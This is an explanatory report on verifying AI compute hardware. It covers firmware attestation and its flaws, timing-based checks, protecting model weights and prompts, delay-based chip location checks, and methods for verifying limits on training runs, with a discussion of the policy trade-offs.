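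A minimum version is useful only if old firmware cannot sign reports as a newer version. AMD therefore derives the key that signs reports from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so an update also gives the machine a new key. A chain of hashes is one way to build such keys. Suppose the chip hashes its secret 76 times to make the key for version 24, and 77 times for version 23. Firmware with the version 24 key can hash it once more to get the version 23 key. Going the other way would require reversing a hash, which is infeasible, so someone who stole the version 23 key could not sign reports as version 24.

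This recovery fails if the attacker obtains the original secret. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher extracted an SGX root key from the fuses of an older Intel processor. A firmware update cannot change fuses, so the verifier can only reject that chip.

Installing the fix has also been slow, because the check runs so early that the complete fix has to come from the board's maker. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the disclosure, explains that machines without the new board firmware cannot verify patches in the new format. An updated operating system instead gives them the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. These machines keep working but miss every later microcode fix. A customer should therefore ask about the board firmware as well as the operating system.

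### What outsiders can check

Several projects aim to give customers more than a vendor's signature:

| Remedy | What an outsider can check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Published source code | What the code is supposed to do, and some of its flaws | That the machine runs this code |
| Reproducible builds | That the published source produces the signed file | That the source has no flaws |
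| Independent review | That a named reviewer examined the version with this hash | That the reviewer found everything |
| Public release log | That the vendor released this version openly | That the version is safe |
| Open root of trust | The design of the component that checks everything else | That the factory built the chip to that design |

**Published source code** is useful only for the parts it covers. AMD's published SEV source helped the ETH Zurich group find RMPocalypse and Fabricked, but it was older than the firmware on their Zen 5 test machine.

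AMD's openSIL is an open-source library for setting up AMD processors, and coreboot is open-source board firmware. Both run on the main cores after the security processor has started. They help an operator audit a server but are less useful to a remote SEV-SNP customer, because the code that customer must trust runs on the security processor.

Reproducible builds let an outsider check whether a machine's firmware was built from particular source code. Compiling the same source twice often gives different files, because compilers insert dates, file paths and other details. A project with reproducible builds removes these differences, so an outsider can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with the measurement in an attestation report. If the hashes match, any flaw or repair found in the source is also in the machine's firmware.

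**Independent review** suits vendors that will not publish their source code. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, an approved security company reviews a vendor's code in confidence and publishes a short signed report with the firmware's hash and any serious problems that remain. A verifier can then accept only firmware with that hash. But each update changes the hash, so either the vendor gets another review or the customer accepts code that nobody outside the vendor has examined. Reviewers also cannot force a vendor to fix the problems they find, as Google's 2022 warning about SEV-SNP's debug mode showed.

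A public log makes it harder for a vendor to release firmware secretly. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list whose existing entries cannot be changed or removed, and verifiers reject any firmware that is not on it. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so a verifier can check one entry without downloading the whole log. In a log of 1,048,576 releases, 20 hashes are enough to show that a release is included, because the proof needs one hash per level and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. Independent observers also need to compare copies of the log, or the vendor could show different versions to different people.

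According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple records every production build of the software for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' requests, in a public log. Users' devices send data only to servers whose measurements match the log. Apple also gives researchers a virtual copy of the system to test. Apple has as many roles here as NVIDIA has with the H100, and it also runs the servers. But if Apple gave one server special software, it would have to either log that build publicly or accept that users' devices would not send data to that server. A log of GPU firmware would offer the same protection against a special version for one customer.

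Caliptra, announced by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust inside a processor or accelerator. Anyone can read its circuit design, permanent boot code and firmware. It measures the first code that can change and derives keys from the measurement, much as DICE does. It can also require the chip's owner to sign the firmware, which would prevent a vendor from replacing it without the owner's knowledge. The owner of a rented server is usually the operator, so this protects the operator more than the customer.

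A company can support Caliptra without including it in a given accelerator. NVIDIA helped found the project, but the H100, and probably Blackwell, starts from NVIDIA's own closed security processors. The most widely used AI accelerators of 2026 therefore still depend on a closed root of trust. A customer choosing a newer chip should ask whether it includes Caliptra, which version, and which of the chip's other processors Caliptra measures.

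None of these remedies is enough alone. A customer gains most from a firmware version that has been reviewed, built reproducibly from public source, and recorded in a public log, because each step covers a gap left by another. Of the five remedies, a log would be the easiest to add to existing accelerators, since it doesn't require new hardware or the release of source code.

### Why vendors keep code closed

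Vendors have practical reasons to keep firmware secret. It can reveal to competitors how a chip works, and it may contain licensed code that the vendor has no right to publish. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) attributes NVIDIA's silence about its GPUs' native instructions to a wish to avoid compatibility problems between models.

Secrecy might also slow attackers down, and even a short delay can be valuable, as when Google held back the EntrySign details for a month. The case for permanent secrecy is much weaker. AMD's faulty check lasted through several generations of processors, and Google researchers eventually found it by reverse-engineering the update process. A cryptographer reading a public description would probably have objected to CMAC immediately, before AMD sold millions of chips that used it.

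Most of these reasons apply to publishing source code but not to letting reviewers read it in confidence, and none of them applies to publishing a list of hashes.

### Timing instead of a vendor's key

Another approach avoids vendor signatures by measuring how long a device takes to answer. Butterworth and colleagues used this idea to check a laptop's measuring code. SAGE applies it to an NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100:

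1. A trusted program on the host loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends it random numbers.
2. The checking program uses the whole GPU to calculate a checksum of its own code, starting from those numbers.
3. The host confirms that the checksum is right and that it arrived on time.
4. The two sides agree on a key, and the checking program hashes the customer's program and starts it.

The method works only if the checking program leaves the GPU no spare capacity, because altered code could otherwise do its extra work without causing a delay. In tests, the unmodified program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds. With one useless instruction added to the loop, even the fastest run exceeded the limit, at 0.4966 seconds.

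That result comes from a version that does not defend against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the checking program while the checksum reads an untouched one. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite parts of itself as it runs. Doing so cut its use of the GPU to 75% of the maximum, which leaves an attacker spare capacity to hide extra work. Another version restored full use, but the host needed 39 minutes to check each answer.

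In a cluster, a similar GPU in the next rack could also supply the answer on time. The time limit allowed about 2.3 milliseconds more than the average run, and a message can cross a data centre and return in well under one millisecond. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the test until this margin is smaller than the network delay.

SAGE needs no key from NVIDIA, but its trusted program runs in Intel's SGX, and its security also relies on NVIDIA's driver and supporting software. A remote customer therefore still depends on Intel's signatures and on SGX, whose attestation keys the WireTap group has stolen.

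Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, remove secret keys from the device altogether. Their system restores a small computer's memory to a known state, then asks it to combine every word of that memory into one number. Leaving out some random masking, the rule is

new result = (old result × x + next word) mod p

where x is a random number from the verifier and p is a fixed prime. With x = 10, p = 997 and the words 2, 1 and 3, the result goes from 2 to 21 to 213. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processor cores cannot speed it up. Malware hidden in the memory has to swap the original words back in before each reading, and every swap takes time.

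On a board with an Arm processor, reading 192 KB of fast on-chip memory 500 times took 9.6 seconds, with a typical variation of about 0.2 milliseconds. Swapping a single word on each pass added between 1 and 4 milliseconds, depending on where the attacker hid the word. All three detection rules tested caught every attack, although one also rejected 9% of runs with no attack in one of the tests.

One pass over the board's full 4 GB took about 28 minutes. At that speed, the 4 TB in a fully equipped DGX B300 would take about 20 days. A server core is faster than the one on this board, but even one ten times faster would need about two days. The evidence is also weaker at 4 GB, because only one of the two statistical tests clearly separated the attack from normal runs. Doku and Dinda recommend using timing to check the small on-chip memory, then letting the trusted code there hash everything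 else.

Timing checks depend on unmodified hardware and a trusted timer attached to the machine. An interposer that only records traffic would add no delay, so the checks would miss it. System management interrupts are likely to cause trouble on Intel and AMD servers because they let closed firmware take over the processor at any moment. That firmware, which timing checks were meant to avoid relying on, would then disturb the measurement.

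Even a perfect timing test would replace only the vendor's signature. It would show that the expected code is in memory, but someone would still have to check whether that code does what the vendor says and whether it has flaws.

Other timing methods support more modest conclusions. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU puzzles that occupy its processors or memory, and estimate from the response times how busy it is. This works to some extent even when both the host and the GPU are untrustworthy, but they describe the results as indicators rather than proofs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences to recognize an individual GPU and network delays to estimate its location. The method needs no vendor key and works on consumer cards that lack NVIDIA's attestation,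 but the paper cites earlier work showing that an adversary can distort delay-based location estimates.

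## What an outside party could verify about an AI cluster

Customers, users and governments usually want to confirm a claim about how someone uses the cluster, and rarely care about a GPU's firmware for its own sake. Attestation reports alone don't provide enough evidence to confirm any of the four claims below.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Adversary | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved machines receive a model's weights | Attestation before each key release, and a record of every release | Whoever controls the host's software or firmware | Other copies of the weights |
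| Only stated software processes a user's prompts | Prompts encrypted with a key that only this software can use | The company that runs the service | What the software does with the prompts |
| A chip is where its owner says it is | A signed reply that arrives quickly | An owner who can open the chip | Proof that the signing key is still only in that chip |
| A training run kept to an agreed limit | A record of the run that an inspector can test | A developer or government that owns the chips | Chips that nobody declared |

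### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights can stay encrypted on disk and in transit, so their owner can refuse access until the key is released. The confidential virtual machine starts without the key and receives it from a key-release service only after passing the attestation checks. It then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs.

The service should release the key only after checking every report, as it does in the ENCLAVEX design. If it checked only the CPU's report, the CVM could have the key before anyone had checked the GPUs.

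In 2024, OpenAI proposed encrypting weights so that only particular GPUs or groups of GPUs could decrypt them. This could keep unencrypted weights out of the host's memory, where an interposer might expose them. The GPUs would need to be able to hold decryption keys as well as sign reports.

These designs suit a developer that distrusts a cloud company. A government would find it harder to check the developer's own claim. The key service's log might record 576 releases to 576 approved servers, but the developer created the weights and could have kept an unencrypted copy. To rule that out, the developer would have to train the model on protected machines from the start, with software that never exports readable weights, and an inspector would have to examine that software.

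### Keeping prompts within stated software

In 2024, Microsoft described a design for private inference (running a trained model on users' requests). The user's software encrypts a prompt with a public key from a key service. The protected virtual machine that receives the prompt needs the matching private key to decrypt it. The key service releases that key only if the machine's attestation meets a set policy. The key service also runs in a trusted execution environment, so that Microsoft's administrators cannot simply take the keys.

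With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device itself checks the servers against Apple's public log, then encrypts each request so that only specific servers can decrypt it. The private keys stay on those servers, so no key service has to release them. Microsoft's key service makes it easier to add or replace servers, but a mistake in its release policy could expose every user's prompts.

In a third design, published by Anthropic in 2025, a small loader program in a protected virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. This design could work with accelerators that have no confidential mode, but users would then have less evidence about what happens to their data inside the accelerator.

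In all three designs, approved software might still save prompts for abuse investigations or send parts of them to a search engine, and an outside party could not tell this from the software's measurement.

The program that checks the attestation is another weak point. When a user opens a chatbot in a browser, the company running it normally supplies the checking code with the page, so it could send one user a page that skips the check. Separate client software from a source the user trusts would prevent this.

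### Bounding a chip's distance

Attestation reports don't contain a trustworthy location. A chip could report GPS coordinates, but GPS signals can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, cites an experiment that did this for about $200. GPS signals also may not reach the inside of a data centre.

The study favours measuring delay instead. A *landmark*, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the measured time covers both directions, so

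maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 km

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is at most 4 × 200 = 800 km away, or 1,200 km if the signals travel by radio at about 300 km per millisecond. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there in either case.

An owner can defeat an ordinary attestation check by forwarding the nonce to a distant GPU, but that doesn't help here because the extra journey takes time. However, a slow reply doesn't prove that the GPU is far away. A reply after 25 milliseconds could come from Hainan, or from a GPU in Singapore with a poor connection. Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. With the stricter limit of 300 km per millisecond, IAPS's experiments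 suggest that the check might fail to confirm a truthfully reported location more than half the time.

The timing must be much tighter near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad at the stricter limit, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took a full millisecond, even a chip in the same room as the landmark would fail.

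Estimates of how precisely the method can locate a chip vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. In a test for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the delays ruled out nine of 11 false locations for a rented GPU.

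### Stolen keys and silent chips

The calculation depends on the signing key existing only inside the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that an owner with laboratory equipment might extract the key. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use it to answer the landmark while the GPU ran in China.

A proposed alternative is to recognize a GPU by small manufacturing differences. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from one GPU to another. A random number from the verifier changes the race, so the owner can't reuse an old answer. The manufacturer would record many races for each GPU before selling it.

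In a test with 24 H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in running time would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, enough to hide a 2,900 km move. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as a GPU ages or changes temperature.

Delay checks also can't locate chips that are switched off, because those chips can't respond to a landmark server. Chips are off during shipping, which is when smugglers usually divert them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A regulator would need a registry of every exported chip so that it could investigate those that never respond.

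*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends combining delay checks with physical ones. An inspector could visit, or require an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this need not be very disruptive, because operators already replace failed chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

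Inspections also have weaknesses. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Supermicro of showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas allegedly carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. A non-working replica cannot sign a nonce, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming serial numbers by attesting a chip while it is switched on.

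### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that NVIDIA had built an optional location check that uses its GPUs' confidential-computing functions. NVIDIA presented the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a monitoring tool for customers to install. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, the software could not switch off a GPU, even one that NVIDIA found in China.

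On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The software lets them show the identity and location of their hardware in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

NVIDIA's software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about the number in two and a half of the 100-megawatt Vera Rubin sites NVIDIA describes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for companies that refuse. The attestation part still does not cover the H100 and H200.

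The US Congress is considering a legal requirement, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

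Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee leader whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 4, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act's requirements have changed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version that required location verification within 180 days and ordered a study of further features, such as tamper protection or a way to slow chips down, which could become mandatory within two years. The version the House committee approved was more flexible. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms and did not require companies to add tracking technology or remote shutdown.

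Eastland reports that the act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the department accepted inventory records alone, a company might comply without providing any signed evidence from its chips.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in China could rent GPUs that never leave Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS issued separate rules on remote access to deal with this.

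### Checking the size of a training run

An agreement to limit training might set a maximum number of arithmetic operations for one model. Suppose the limit is 10^25. If 10,000 GPUs average 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 1.04 × 10^25

operations, slightly more than the limit.

Attestation alone would not reveal the violation. The GPUs would have the same firmware measurements whether they had spent the month training one large model, training a hundred small ones or running weather forecasts. Measuring the training program would help only a little, because the same program can train a small or a large model depending on its settings. Some training also looks much like ordinary use, since the model spends most of its time generating answers for another program to score. The timing puzzles that Monfared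 and colleagues tested could indicate that a GPU is busy, but not what it is computing.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind language model, proposes a way to connect the chips to the training:

1. Each chip's firmware occasionally stores a hash of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights.
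3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
4. The inspectors check the transcript, partly by repeating sections of the training to see whether they produce the recorded weights.

Random sampling works well because large training runs need many chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a secret run, a random sample of 44 chips would include at least one of them 99% of the time. If it used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 450 to have the same chance of finding one. They would also need stored hashes from the period of the run, since a chip might have worked on something else at other times.

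The training transcript would contain some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer and the outside party would need a machine they both trust on which to repeat the training. The firmware that stores the hashes also has to withstand tampering by an owner who can work on the chip for months.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes flexHEG, stronger hardware that would put an accelerator and an additional security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor what the accelerator does and could enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on training. Outsiders could inspect the design, and the parties could update the rules later. The hardware could provide evidence about the computation itself, but only if the processor could detect when many small jobs belonged to one large training run.

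*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new AI chips with better security would take at least two years to build. A simpler device that fits beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

A 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommends several independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and ways of learning from staff, such as whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed, another might still reveal a violation. Much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested.

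### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods start from a list of known chips. A developer who hides 1,000 GPUs of the kind in the example can reach the 10^25 limit in about 290 days without sending any reports. Every declared chip could pass its checks during that time.

Finding hidden chips requires evidence from outside the cluster. Only a few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new ones at the factory and track them through each sale. Chips already in use are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers as possible sources of information about them, but describes this approach as less reliable than controlling new production.

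### The case for verification, and the objections

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes cheating more expensive, even if it doesn't stop every cheat, especially since BIS has too few staff to inspect every site. IAPS suggests that better tracking could reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries. An executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the company would adopt Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval. The executive also worried that the new export rules were slowing down honest buyers.

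Verification could also help rival governments agree on limits, because neither would have to take the other's word. But governments are also the owners with the most time and money to defeat the hardware's protections. A cloud company that depends on NVIDIA for its next shipment has a strong reason not to tamper with its GPUs, while a government that has decided to break an agreement may be willing to destroy hundreds of chips to learn how to extract a key.

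Vendor control of attestation is a problem for all sides. NVIDIA controls most of the attestation process for its GPUs and earns money from selling more of them. A US regulator might doubt that NVIDIA would report a large customer, while a foreign government might doubt that it would resist pressure from the US government. Independent landmarks and public firmware logs would reduce reliance on NVIDIA, but the keys would still come from the company.

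Privacy is easier to protect when verifying a device's location than when verifying training. A flexHEG device could measure its distance from a landmark without identifying itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. Checking a training transcript reveals much more, even if inspectors see only the final result.

The cost depends heavily on whether the chips need new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware for delay checks would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Chip makers could easily afford that. Enclosures and extra processors for millions of chips would cost far more, and somebody would have to install and inspect them.

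Critics also fear that a location check could become a remote switch. NVIDIA argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a similar objection to location features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip can work.

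A delay check only requires the chip to sign a nonce, so it does not need a way to disable the chip. But IAPS also discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove its location. A vendor could add that function later in a signed firmware update, and owners who cannot read the firmware would have trouble telling such an update from an ordinary security fix.
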